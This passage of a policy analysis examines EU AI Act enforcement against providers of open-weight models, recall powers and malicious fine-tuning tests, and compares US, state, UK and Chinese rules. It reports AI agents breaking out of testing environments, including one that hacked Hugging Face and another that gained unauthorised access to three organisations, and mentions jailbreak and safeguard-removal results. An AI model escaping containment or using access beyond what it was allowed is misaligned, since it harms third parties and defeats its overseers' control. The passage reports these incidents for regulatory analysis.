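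A recall would therefore take a useful model away from hospitals and researchers, who are among the users least likely to cause harm, while leaving it with criminals. The Commission would need to consider whether the remaining benefit made the recall proportionate. The case for a recall is strongest in the first hours after release, when few people have downloaded the weights, or if the main danger comes from widespread casual misuse.

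Restricting a model before its weights are public is much more effective than restricting it afterward. If a provider starts with hosted access, as Mistral did with Mistral Large 4, the Commission can still stop the release of the weights. Acting on a serious concern raised during such a preview could prevent any copies from spreading.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers over providers on 24 August 2026, when it issued formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the Commission asked all recipients about their general duties and also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55.

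Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, were among five developers that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

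The question about monitoring is awkward for providers of open-weight models because they cannot monitor downloaded copies. The natural follow-up question is how they made sure before release that this would be acceptable. None of the topics Virkkunen described was specific to open weights or fine-tuning.

Most of the enforcement that followed concerned AI agents that had broken out of their testing environments. In the summer, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had not published their weights, so a recall would have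 been technically simple.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later also asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

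Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the testing of unreleased models, because of its exemption for research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A provider might therefore argue that the AI Office cannot regulate a malicious fine-tuning test done before release. The exemption would not excuse the provider from doing the test, however, because Article 55 applies once the model is on the market, and Recital 114 expects evaluation to have taken place beforehand. The exemption could matter more if a maliciously fine-tuned model leaked from the laboratory before the ordinary version was released.

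No enforcement action reported by early December 2026 appears to have concerned the risks of an open-weight model. The AI Office may have asked about them in requests that are not public. It has had only four months to enforce the rules, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were an obvious priority. But providers of open-weight models still have no example of how much fine-tuning the AI Office expects in testing.

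It is uncertain whether the AI Office has the capacity to run such tests itself. In 2025, the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on innovation policy and other parts of the Act. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. In November, the panel discussed work on evaluations and on biological and cyber risks, all of which would be relevant to a test of capability gain.

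*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes separate channels through which the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers can now also report problems to the AI Office. An employee who knew that a provider had skipped fine-tuning tests could report it confidentially before the weights were published, when the information would be most useful.

In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims. Verification would be easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a provider claimed that fine-tuning added only three points to a dangerous-capability score, the AI Office or a university could download the weights and try to produce a larger increase with its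 own fine-tuning.

### How other governments treat alterable models

Outside the EU, governments have discussed malicious fine-tuning more often than they have required anyone to test for it.

| Measure | Status | Treatment of fine-tuning or safeguard removal |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report on open-weight models (US, 2024) | Advice | Discusses both as features of open weights |
| CAISI tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models (US) | Government evaluations | Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards used prompts, and the Kimi K3 assessment reports no fine-tuning |
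| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Would have required developers to assess risks from later modifications |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force | Counts the developer's own fine-tuning as training compute, with no express test for outsiders' changes |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Signed, then amended | Original version required tests of whether a model could be modified dangerously |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory powers over developers | Studies safeguards that resist fine-tuning |
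| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | Guidance | Covers misuse of open models by criminals |

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them, because it did not think the evidence at the time justified restrictions. CAISI has in practice taken over NTIA's role in this area, and it tests models after or shortly before release. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. That gap matters a good deal for hosted services but less for open weights, because an attacker could also remove the refusals of a model that scored 8%.

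California's SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers of the largest models to describe how their testing assessed the risks of modifications after training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after strong opposition from companies and researchers who feared it would harm open-weight development. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also explain how they protect unreleased weights, but the law has no equivalent rule for released ones.

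New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, required developers to test whether a model could "be modified" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the explicit reference to modification appears not to have survived. Lawmakers in both states had a clause that could have settled the question for open-weight models but ended up with more general wording. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on advanced AI but had passed none.

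The UK has more technical expertise in this area than legal power over developers. Its AI Security Institute helped produce the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtered training data and contributed an attack to the study by Che and colleagues. However, it needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release, and it cannot order them to fine-tune their own models or delay a release.

China's framework is guidance, and its more specific rules mostly concern services offered to the public. A national standard for generative AI services expects a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Like other tests of models as released, this one misses what happens after fine-tuning. A Chinese developer could meet the standard with its hosted service and still publish weights from which others could remove the refusals within minutes. Article 55 also applies to the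 developer if it offers those weights in the EU and the model is in the systemic-risk class.
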